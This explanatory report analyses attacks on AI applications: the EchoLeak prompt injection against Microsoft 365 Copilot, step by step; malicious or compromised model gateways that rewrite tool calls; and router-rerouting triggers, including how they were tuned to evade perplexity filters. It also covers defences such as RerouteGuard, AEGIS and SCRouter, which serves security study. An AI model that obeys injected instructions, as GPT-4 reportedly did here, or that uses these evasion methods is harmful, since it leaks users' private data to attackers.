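This is true whenever f is above 23%. At AdaptPrint's accuracy of 80.6%, the attacker would succeed about half the time, and at LLMmap's 36.6%, about 23% of the time. Both success rates are higher than the attacker would get by relying on transfer. The figures come from different studies with different models, so they only indicate that identification doesn't have to be very accurate to be worthwhile.

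The assumption about wrong guesses also understates the attacker's chances in some cases. The attacker model trained on Muse Spark 1.2 still succeeded on 45.4% of single tries against version 1.3, so mistaking one version for the next would be a fairly small setback.

Tailoring an injection to one model can depend on transfer from others. When Yin and colleagues trained an attacker model from scratch on GPT-5.6 Terra alone, it never succeeded, because it had no successful attempts to learn from. Training on Muse Spark worked because the attacker model had already learned from other targets and sometimes succeeded from the start.

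Other attacks are easy to tailor to a particular model. Li, Wang and colleagues estimate that developing a prompt that exhausts computing time costs about two cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 44 cents for the OpenAI model they tested. An attacker targeting a particular service therefore has little reason to reuse a prompt made for another model.

Transfer matters more when many different models will read the same text, as with an injection on a popular web page. Suppose a tailored injection works 60% of the time on one model and 5% on each of the others, while a general one works 20% of the time on every model. The table gives the average success rate across all agents that visit the page.

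| Share of visitors using the targeted model | Tailored injection | General injection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 40% | 27% | 20% |
| 80% | 49% | 20% |

In this example, the tailored injection is better once the targeted model accounts for more than about 27% of visits. The same applies within one application that switches between models. If the router sends most requests of a certain kind to one model, the attacker does better to tailor the injection to that model. If the router spreads them evenly over many models, a general injection may work more often.

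## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an injection that needed no jailbreak

An injection meant for many models works best if it asks for nothing any of them would refuse. EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025, shows how much damage such an injection could do. The security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain confidential data from a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing an employee, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

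Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, and answers questions using the employee's emails, files and chats. Below, "Copilot" means this product, not GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant.

### From an email to a leak

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' own account. In general terms, the attack had five steps:

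1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. Only staff could use Copilot, but anyone could send them email.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with internal data.
3. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions failed to flag the email.
4. The underlying model followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive information from the prompt and put it into the web address of an image in its answer.
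5. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

Two other protections should have blocked the last step. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere on request.

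The classifier failed because the email never mentioned AI and addressed its instructions to the employee. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. Ordinary office email is full of instructions, so a classifier that flagged every email that contained them would be useless.

The attacker also needed Copilot to retrieve the email, which it does only if the email seems relevant to the employee's question. So Aim wrote a long email covering many subjects employees were likely to ask about. Ravia says this worked for various topics but gives no success rate. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link or an attachment, but they still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

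Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the attack the first known case of a prompt injection being used to steal data in practice from a production AI system. Most of the method was older. Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, and Copilot itself was one of the earlier targets. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that in February 2024 a researcher found that an email could make Copilot retrieve sensitive information from the inbox and put it into a link, although that version required the user to click the link.

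### Severity and repair

The public record of the flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists two severity scores on a ten-point scale. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it also judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and make limited changes to data.

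Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

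Microsoft said that no customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft's advisory, nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, and Aim knew of no victims. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone exploited the flaw, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and employees would have noticed little during an attack. However, Ravia says that administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack, so organisations using Copilot were very likely at risk until the repair.

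### Why the model had nothing to refuse

Refusal training mostly concerns what someone asks for. Finding the most sensitive item in a set of documents is a reasonable task if their owner requests it, perhaps before sharing a folder. The problem with EchoLeak was that an outsider made the request and received the result. To notice this, a model has to keep track of where each instruction in its prompt came from, which is difficult.

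Access permissions didn't stop the attack either, because Copilot retrieved only data that the employee was entitled to read. The outsider reached that data by getting Copilot to use the employee's access.

The email did contain one suspicious instruction, which Ravia calls the attack's "core red flag" because it told the model to use private data from outside the email. A careful human assistant might have found that odd. The email looked ordinary enough to get past Microsoft's classifier and the model Copilot used at the time, which Ravia identifies as GPT-4, but a more cautious model might have ignored it.

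Developers now train models to resist injections, which is a separate skill from refusing harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 handled harmful requests about as well as Fable 5 but was much easier to mislead with injections in coding. A model's good record against jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that it would have resisted EchoLeak.

### What a change of model would leave in place

Most of the chain didn't involve the underlying model:

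| Part of the attack | Does it depend on the underlying model? |
|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves an email from outside | No, this is a search function |
| The classifier misses the instructions | No, the classifier is a separate system |
| Outside text and private data enter the same prompt | No, the front end assembles the prompt |
| The model follows the email | Yes |
| The model selects the data and writes a working address | Yes, though any capable model can do this |
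| The answer page sends the data out | No, this depends on the filter and the approved addresses |

The chance of a leak is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded:

chance of a leak = r × u × f × e

Here r is the chance that Copilot retrieves the email, u the chance that the email goes unflagged, f the chance that the model follows it, and e the chance that the data gets out. If r is 40%, u is 90%, f is 50% and e is 100%, the attack works on 18% of employees. Switching to a model that follows the email only 5% of the time lowers this to 1.8%. But an attacker can email a whole company, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one leak among 100 employees would still be about 84%. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that ignores the email once will probably ignore it again. Blocking the route the data takes out makes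 e zero, so no data leaves by that route whichever model is running.

EchoLeak's weaknesses in retrieval, filtering and display would therefore probably have survived a change of model. This is an inference, as Ravia reports no test with a model other than GPT-4, but it fits Microsoft's own description of Copilot. On the company's community site, tannerbriggs (2025), a Microsoft employee, assured customers that updates to the underlying model don't alter Copilot's controls, configurations or security. An update that leaves the controls unchanged would also leave any flaws in them.

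If Microsoft had replaced the model but left the rest of Copilot unchanged, the same email might not have worked. The standard hand-written injection that Yin and colleagues tried, for example, failed every time on most of their targets. An attacker might have had to rewrite the email, but could have reused the rest of the attack.

Similar flaws elsewhere give the inference some support. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and a user's connected accounts. In ShadowLeak too, an email contained hidden instructions, and the assistant could read a private inbox and send data to an outside address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no sign of real victims. Willison attributes such cases to the same combination of private data, malicious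 text and a way to send data out.

Copilot's history supports this. Microsoft fixed the earlier link flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had found another way to get data out. Microsoft has since disclosed more flaws in the product family, including a command-injection flaw in Word's Copilot in October 2025 (GCVE, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). The record doesn't include the mechanism, so the flaw may have little in common with EchoLeak.

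Gruss agrees that the basic flaw is that agents process trusted and untrusted text together, but he thinks the remedy could come from the models as well as the applications. If a model could reliably separate instructions from information, mixing an outsider's email with private files would be much less dangerous. The measured injection rates suggest that current models are getting better at this but can't yet do it reliably.

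### The models Copilot offers now

At the time of EchoLeak, an attacker could assume that an OpenAI model would read the email. Microsoft (2025) added Anthropic's models that September, at first only in the Researcher agent and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. By November 2026, the choice was much wider:

- **OpenAI.** GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra began rolling out on 20 November, according to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026).
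- **Anthropic.** Claude models work in Copilot's chat, the Office apps, the coding tool and Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, according to Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*.
- **xAI.** Members of Microsoft's early-access programme can test Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, except in the EU, the UK and a few other European countries, as Endicott, in *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot*, reports.

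Lamanna also mentions models that Microsoft operates itself. Users can pick a model or let Copilot choose, and Dutchcowboys' *Microsoft gaat Copilot meer een hub maken voor al je werkzaamheden* says that the automatic choice considers quality, speed and cost. Administrators control which companies' models are available. In the EU, Claude was off by default in early November, but erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft will turn it on by default on 9 December. Claude may then process the email of firms that never chose it.

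These models share much of the same front end. Endicott reports that Microsoft's system prompts and guardrails also apply to outside companies' models. Both new OpenAI models get an employee's files, meetings and chats through a shared component, Work IQ, which respects existing permissions. Microsoft can therefore repair a flaw like EchoLeak once for every model, but a new flaw in the shared parts would probably expose them all.

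### Jailbreaks and ordinary-looking instructions compared

Someone planting an injection can ask for something the model would normally refuse and include a jailbreak, or ask for something that looks like part of the job. Each has its own obstacles:

| | Injection with a jailbreak | Ordinary-looking injection |
|---|---|---|
| Must get past | Refusal training, safety classifiers and injection defences | Injection defences |
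| Attacker mainly needs to know | How the underlying model refuses | What the front end retrieves, which tools it has and where its output goes |
| Can ask for | Anything the model is able to do | Only what fits the user's work |
| Damage depends on | The model's knowledge, plus the application's data and tools | The application's data and tools |
| After a change of model | The jailbreak may stop working | The request still looks ordinary, but the new model may be more suspicious |

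Suppose a dishonest hotel sends the travel agency's assistant a booking confirmation that asks it to include the guest's passport number in a link to the booking page. This might look normal, because hotels often need that number. A request for every customer's passport number would look strange, and a request for help breaking into the agency's computers would probably prompt a refusal. Without a jailbreak, the attacker is therefore limited to asking for one passport number.

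That limit matters little when an application has a lot of valuable data. An office assistant routinely searches confidential files, so a very harmful request can look like its normal work. In a chatbot with no private data or tools, an ordinary-looking injection can do little more than distort the answer, and an attacker who wants dangerous technical instructions still needs a jailbreak.

Ordinary-looking injections only require a model to read a document, follow directions and format an answer, which every useful model can do. Ravia points out that GPT-4's skill at complex tasks also made it good at following an attacker's complicated instructions. A more capable model may therefore be easier to exploit, as with the rule files that Wang and colleagues tested, unless its developer has also trained it to distrust outside text.

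The rule-file injection carried over to new models better than QueryIPI's injections did. This may be partly because it was written only to get a different software package, while QueryIPI's were written to get harmful commands. But the two attacks also put their text in different places, so the comparison can't show how much the wording mattered.

A proper test would develop an ordinary-looking injection and a jailbreak on one model, then try both on many others. Both would sit in the same place in the same application and aim at the same result, such as sending a particular file to an outside address. If the ordinary-looking injection works at similar rates across the models while the jailbreak's rates vary widely, the models differ mainly in their refusal training. If both vary equally, the models must also differ in how readily they follow a stranger's instructions, and avoiding a refusal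 would help the attacker less than EchoLeak suggests.

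## Compromised and dishonest gateways

Unlike EchoLeak, an attack through the gateway doesn't need the underlying model to follow instructions in an email. Some attackers break into a gateway an honest company runs, while others set up their own and wait for customers.

### Why a gateway can read and change everything

When an application calls a model provider directly, encryption prevents the machines in between from reading the text. When it calls through a gateway, the first encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, explain that gateways work this way by design, because they check who is calling, attach their own key for the provider and count tokens for the bill. They call these services routers, meaning that each one picks which provider account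 to use, not which model.

The gateway handles every prompt, document, tool result and reply as plain text, including any passwords in them. It can also change text in either direction. In a rerouting attack, by contrast, the router is honest and the attacker controls only the text of a request.

Suppose a customer asks the travel agency's assistant to book two nights at the Hotel Rosa, and the owner of the gateway prefers the Pool Palace:

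| Message | As written | As the gateway passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Model's tool call | Book the Hotel Rosa, two nights | Book the Pool Palace, two nights |
| Result from the booking system | Pool Palace booked | Hotel Rosa booked |
| Model's answer to the customer | Your room at the Hotel Rosa is booked | No change |

The application makes the wrong booking because the tool call is correctly formed and arrives the same way as every other reply. The customer may not discover the mistake until they arrive.

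A gateway can change the package name in a coding assistant's install command, and the assistant then installs the wrong package with the programmer's permissions. For controlled tests of such attacks, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) provides 400 handwritten forged tool calls, divided equally among running malicious code, writing faulty code, stealing private data and supply-chain attacks. Each comes with a sentence that describes the action as a normal step in the task, so a user who reads only the assistant's messages would see nothing odd.

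### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that companies can run as their own gateway. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month. A LiteLLM gateway stores the keys to a company's accounts with model providers, so one machine may hold all of those keys.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, listed in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They had apparently got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. A group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy earlier, which exposed the credentials LiteLLM used to publish its packages. The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing the source before installing would not have revealed it.

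The malware collected cloud credentials, server keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files where developers often keep passwords. It also installed a backdoor and tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster. In LiteLLM version 1.82.7 it ran when a program loaded the infected file, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if the program did not use LiteLLM.

A mistake by the attackers led to the discovery of the attack. According to Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon* (2026), the second version kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a system at FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI. The attackers then flooded the public discussion with automated spam and used a maintainer's account to close it. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) adds that they used a compromised maintainer account to expose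 70 of the company's private repositories within minutes.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. It also reports that FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after the 40 minutes would have ended. A company checking its own records would be wise to use the longer period.

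It is also unclear how many organisations lost data. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A domain's presence in the archive suggests that the company was exposed, but doesn't show that anyone broke into its systems.

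The security company Trend Micro concluded that the attackers were targeting one developer tool after another, not AI specifically. LiteLLM was a valuable target because it holds so many keys in one place.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. It also hired an outside firm, Veria Labs, to audit the gateway and started paying for vulnerability reports (Dholakia and Jaffer, *Security Update*, 2026). According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software) and restricted publishing releases to an account tied to one office laptop.

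On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the project's final account of how they did it:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file containing a master key ended up in a public repository. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter an experimental platform for coding agents. The platform held a GitHub access token belonging to an owner of the project's GitHub organisation, which opened every repository without a further login check.
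3. The attacker ran automated build jobs that copied out more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. With the owner's token, the attacker switched off the protections on the release system and pointed it at a malicious repository. Its name differed from the real one by a single hyphen.
5. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The rule about the office laptop might have stopped the last step, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week to release bug fixes faster. Jensen and Wang admit that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

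LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malicious version. A valid signature shows who built a package, so customers who relied on it had no warning. In March, comparing the package with the public source would have exposed the attack. In October, the official source for 1.107.0 was also clean.

Early reports said the stolen tokens came from the logs of LiteLLM's internal gateway, an explanation the project has since withdrawn. The theory was reasonable because gateway logs can collect secrets even without an attacker. In March, LiteLLM had reported a bug that could write API keys in plain text to its spending logs and monitoring data.

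The malicious package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for about two and a half hours, partly because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). That figure excludes the Docker images, and it doesn't show how many victims there were because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The attack did not affect customers who used the private enterprise release.

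This malware also ran whenever Python started. It took much the same credentials as in March, plus browser logins and the login files of AI coding assistants. It also searched the gateway's database for stored provider keys. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals use AI models at the victim's expense. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker had looked mainly for the same kind of key inside LiteLLM's own systems. Access to models, a by-product in March, was probably a main goal in October.

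Both attacks also installed tools for running further code, which could have let the attackers change a model's replies on an infected gateway. None of these accounts describes the malware doing this.

### Testing 428 gateways for tampering

Some developers buy model access from small resellers or use free gateways run by strangers. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid services from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley describes the method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers opened an account with each service, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and carried out every tool call that came back. They also exposed decoy credentials to the services, including Amazon keys that alert their owner when someone uses them.

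The study divides misbehaviour into changing replies and stealing secrets. It also distinguishes two ways of making changed replies harder to notice: swapping one software package for another and making changes only under certain conditions.

| What happened | Services |
|---|---|
| The service changed a tool call to an attacker's command or package | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| It did so only under certain conditions | 2 of those 9 |
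| Someone used a decoy Amazon credential | 17 |
| Someone took cryptocurrency using a decoy key | 1 |

About 2% of the services changed tool calls. The paid services don't look any safer than the free ones, but with one case among 28 paid services, their true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. The sample came from marketplaces and online communities, so the results are a poor guide to established commercial gateways.

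The figures are probably too low for the kind of service tested. One service waited for 50 requests before it changed anything. Another acted only when the agent was working on Rust or Go programming projects and running commands without asking for approval. A short test would have missed both, and may have missed others like them.

A later study of similar services, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), found no confirmed injection. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 2.1% of services changed tool calls, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them about half the time. The later study also sent only harmless questions and setup requests and never ran the returned commands, so it may not have met the conditions that trigger injection in some services.

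A theft doesn't prove that the gateway's operator was responsible, because the gateway may pass requests on to other gateways. Liu and colleagues showed how this could happen by leaking an OpenAI key on purpose. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The researchers also set up poorly secured decoy gateways, which handled two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding assistant Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the assistant was already running commands without approval. The programmers presumably didn't know that their work was passing through a stranger's machine, and a malicious operator could have changed the commands.

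### Charging for one model and using another

A dishonest gateway can also make money by secretly answering with a weaker model than the one the customer paid for. For example, it might charge 12 cents for an answer from a strong model that costs it 10 cents. It keeps 2 cents if it uses that model and 11 cents if it uses a weak model that costs 1 cent. It can hide the switch because it can put any model's name on the reply.

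It is unclear how common compromised and dishonest gateways are. *What the Middleman Delivers* comes closest to measuring this, by comparing the accuracy of answers, the tool permissions and the usage billed across different services. The researchers keep the services anonymous and the full requests and replies private. This protects the researchers and their accounts but prevents outsiders from rescoring the answers.

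Accuracy tests can catch a gateway that always substitutes a weaker model. If the strong model answers 180 of 200 test questions correctly and the weak one 160, full substitution lowers the score by 20, while chance typically moves it by about four. But a gateway that substitutes the weak model for one request in ten would score about 178, which is within normal variation. It could also detect well-known test questions and send those to the strong model.

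Fingerprinting is another possible test, but even AdaptPrint was wrong roughly one time in five, so a customer who relied on a single fingerprinting test would accuse many honest gateways.

Worse answers don't prove substitution either. A commentary on the site Tech Trenches describes a 2025 bug at Anthropic that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform. Users got worse answers without any error message, so someone using an honest gateway at the time might well have blamed the gateway.

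### Running the gateway in attested hardware

Liu and colleagues tested three customer-side defences: blocking any action that a policy doesn't allow, screening replies for anything unusual, and keeping a log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Xie, Wu and colleagues report that attackers can evade all three. Screening replies also can't protect a password that the gateway has already read in the request.

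They propose a gateway called AEGIS, which keeps the text away from its own operator. It handles the text inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's administrator can't read or alter. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program the enclave is running. AEGIS works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the enclave program's source code, together with a short code calculated from the finished program, called its measurement. Changing the program changes the measurement.
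2. The client inspects the source, builds the program and checks that it gets the same measurement.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's computer asks for the attestation and compares the measurements. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. If they match, it sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The enclave passes the request to the provider and returns the reply without changing either. It can send text only to addresses built into the program.

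The operator can still check accounts, choose which provider account to use and bill for tokens. In the booking example, it could no longer see or change the hotel name.

Xie, Wu and colleagues built a version of AEGIS on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. All four kinds of attack from Liu and colleagues' study worked on an ordinary gateway but failed on AEGIS. The trusted part of the program is only 851 lines long. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds per request, measured with a local stand-in for the provider so that variations in the provider's speed wouldn't affect the result. Few users would notice this delay, since models often take seconds to answer.

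The operator still learns the length and timing of each message, who sent it and which provider received it, and can make requests fail. The design also depends on sound hardware and an honest provider. The enclave is built to deliver text unchanged, so an indirect injection in a document would still reach the model.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is harmless, so someone has to read the code. In a test with ten planted flaws, one coding agent found all ten and another found eight. A client who relied on the second agent could have approved a program that leaked data.

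AEGIS also wouldn't have prevented some of the worst damage from the LiteLLM attacks, because it stores provider keys outside the enclave, where malware on the operator's machine could still steal them. The enclave never changes a message, so it can't translate requests between providers' formats, and that translation is a major reason to use a gateway. A router that scores the text of requests would also have to run inside the enclave, which would make the trusted program longer and harder to check.

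### Provider-signed responses

The provider could instead sign each reply with a key that the gateway doesn't have. If the gateway changed the Hotel Rosa to the Pool Palace, the signature would no longer match, and the application could refuse to make the booking. The signature would also have to cover the request, or the gateway could change the request and return the provider's signed reply to the altered version.

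| | Provider-signed responses | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator read the text? | Yes | No |
| Can the operator change a reply unnoticed? | No | No |
| Can the operator substitute a cheaper model? | Not unnoticed, if the signature covers the model's name | Probably not, because it can't edit the request |
| Who has to adopt it? | The model provider | The gateway's operator |

Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no provider offered this kind of protection. Xie, Wu and colleagues therefore designed AEGIS to work without the providers' help. They also point out that an agent may act on the first part of a reply before the rest arrives, so a check at the end could come too late. AEGIS protects each part as it arrives. An application could instead wait for the signature before running a tool, but this would add some delay.

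A company that wants to reassure its customers has a reason to adopt AEGIS, unlike a reseller that makes money from reading its customers' traffic. Signatures would work even with a dishonest gateway, as long as the application rejected unsigned replies. They would have exposed the nine services that changed tool calls, but not the 17 linked to the use of decoy credentials, because stealing credentials doesn't alter the reply.

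## Defending the router and the models behind it

Most operators will need several defences, because a defence against rerouting does not stop an injected instruction to email a private file. That requires a separate control, such as a limit on sending email. A request passes through these defences in roughly this order: checks on its text and sender, the router itself, a safety check shared by all the models, and limits on what the application may do.

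### Filtering unnatural text

The triggers that force a router to choose the expensive model usually look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to reject text that no person would write. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

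If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary sentences score much lower than random tokens because most of their words are easy to guess from the ones before them.

Shafran and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a small, old model. A filter has to be cheap, because one that cost as much as a call to the strong model would cancel the savings from routing. On school maths problems, with a trigger made for similarity-weighted ranking, a perplexity threshold of 55 flagged 97% of the altered requests and 3% of the ordinary ones.

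They then searched for triggers that read more naturally. The new search looked for the trigger c that maximised:

S(c‖x) − α·|PPL(c) − ρ|

S(c‖x) is still the router's score for the trigger and question together. PPL(c) is the trigger's perplexity, ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary maths questions, and α, set to 0.01, scales the penalty. A trigger whose perplexity is 50 away from ρ loses 0.5 from its score, a heavy penalty when the router's scores run from 0 to 1.

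A perplexity threshold of 55 caught none of the requests altered with one of the new triggers, and other thresholds did little better. In a random pair of one altered and one ordinary request, the altered one had the higher perplexity 50–55% of the time on MT-Bench and MMLU, and 66–71% of the time on the maths problems. A useless filter would score 50% on this measure and a perfect one 100%.

Evading the filter makes the attack less effective. Across the four routers and three benchmarks, the average upgrade rate fell from 94% to 81%. The largest drop was against the BERT classifier on MMLU, from 100% to 66%.

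The threshold also has to suit the traffic. *RerouteGuard* reports an average perplexity of 39 for ordinary maths problems and 49 for open-ended MT-Bench questions, so a threshold of 55 would probably flag many ordinary chat requests. The researchers instead set the threshold at 224, the highest perplexity among their ordinary requests. This avoided false alarms, but the filter missed every readable trigger written by GPT-4o, and on MMLU it also missed the gibberish triggers.

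An operator must also decide what to do with a flagged request. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting it or sending it to the weak model. Sending it to the weak model stops someone who wants the strong model cheaply, but it helps someone who wants the weak model to answer a harmful request, because that person could add gibberish on purpose to get the request flagged. If the weak model is less strict, rejecting the request is safer.

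Shafran and colleagues also considered having a large language model judge or paraphrase each request. Both add a model call to every request, and paraphrasing can make the answers worse. Having several routers vote doesn't help much either. In *RerouteGuard*, attacks on a majority vote of the four RouteLLM routers still succeeded 99–100% of the time, perhaps because all four were trained on the same data.

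### Watching how often a user reaches the strong model

Shafran and colleagues also propose monitoring how often each user's requests go to the strong model, instead of how the requests are worded. Suppose a router normally sends 20% of requests to the strong model. A typical user who makes 50 requests will reach it about 10 times, while someone who adds a trigger to every request might reach it 45 times. The operator could raise the threshold for that user until their share returned to normal.

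This defense works however natural the trigger looks, but a student with 50 hard physics problems would look just like an attacker and start getting worse answers. The router also has no history for a new user, so an attacker can open many accounts and make only a few requests from each. Charging for accounts would make this more expensive. Shafran and colleagues suggest the defense but don't test it.

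Monitoring is less useful against an attacker who wants to send harmful requests to the weaker model. The attacker may need only one successful request. Their requests also reach the strong model less often than usual, as would those of a user asking easy questions.

### RerouteGuard: comparing a request with normal ones

*RerouteGuard*, from January 2026, also introduces a detector of the same name, which sits in front of the router. It compares each new request with requests known to be normal:

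1. The detector picks four normal requests from its training data and pairs the new request with each of them.
2. A small text model turns both requests in a pair into lists of numbers.
3. A classifier uses the numbers to decide whether the two requests belong to the same group, either both normal or both altered.
4. If the classifier finds a mismatch in at least three of the four pairs, the detector blocks the request. Otherwise it passes the request to the router.

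"Which rooms allow dogs?" should match "How long do I boil an egg?" even though the subjects differ, because neither contains a trigger.

The researchers trained the detector on simple questions, with and without triggers. They made 50 triggers with each of the three attack methods they had studied and kept some back for testing. Comparing requests in pairs was important, because a classifier that looked at one request at a time worked well on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of normal MMLU and maths questions as attacks. It had probably learned to recognise the chat questions in its training data and treated other kinds of question as suspicious.

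The paper claims over 99% detection accuracy, and attack success fell to 0% on all four routers. It reports a false positive rate below 2.5% in the introduction and below 4% in the conclusion. The detector was 96% accurate in a separate test on genuinely hard questions, which may explain the higher figure. At these rates, an application with 10,000 ordinary requests a day could wrongly block a few hundred of them, and hard questions may be affected most. The detector takes nine milliseconds per request, compared with 40 for the fastest of the four routers.

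Two widely used safety filters did much worse on the same requests. Prompt Guard flagged nearly all the normal requests. Llama Guard did no better than chance, which isn't surprising, since it is designed to detect harmful content and an ordinary question with a trigger contains none.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the detector. The score search, which had access to the detector's estimate for each candidate trigger, succeeded 0% of the time. The gradient search, which had access to the detector's internal parameters, succeeded 26–32% of the time, compared with 86–99% without a detector. Few attackers will have those parameters unless the operator uses a published copy of the detector. But if some triggers get past the detector almost every time, an attacker needs to find only one.

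The 0% result may partly reflect a weak attack. The search checked each trigger without a question attached, and the earlier experiments showed that a trigger can behave differently when joined to a question. The researchers also left out written triggers, because writing them uses no feedback. A real attacker could ask a language model for 100 written triggers and keep any that got through.

The tests also cover only attempts to reach the strong model. The researchers didn't try the detector on their set of harmful prompts, so it is unknown how well it would stop someone from sending those prompts to the weak model.

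### SCRouter: security as a routing criterion

A router can also take security into account when it chooses a model. Zhang and colleagues found that most existing routers were little or no better than chance at picking a safe model for unfamiliar attacks. They propose a router called SCRouter, which chooses both a model and a token budget that limits the length of the answer.

For each request x and each combination a of model and budget, SCRouter predicts usefulness, Q_U, and security, Q_S. Security means refusing a harmful request or resisting a malicious instruction. Each prediction allows for the possibility that the answer gets cut off:

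Q = πF + (1 − π)T

Here π is the chance that the answer finishes within the budget, F is its expected quality if it finishes and T is its expected quality if it doesn't. A truncated solution to a maths problem is rarely useful, but a truncated reply to a harmful request is often still safe. One of the models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was most secure with a budget of 120 tokens. Its usefulness score was 40.5% with that budget and rose to 79.4% at about 4,000 tokens.

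A small classifier then estimates w, the probability that the request is a matter of security. SCRouter combines the two predictions and subtracts the expected cost C:

Q(x,a) = (1 − w)·Q_U(x,a) + w·Q_S(x,a)

choose the a with the highest (1 − μ)·Q(x,a) − μ·C(x,a)

The operator sets μ between 0 and 1, depending on how much cost matters. The invented example below ignores cost and compares two models:

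| Model | Usefulness | Security | Score if w = 0.9 | Score if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Lax | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

When the classifier flags a harmful request and sets w at 0.9, the strict model easily outweighs the lax one, but the lax model dominates if the classifier mislabels the request as ordinary.

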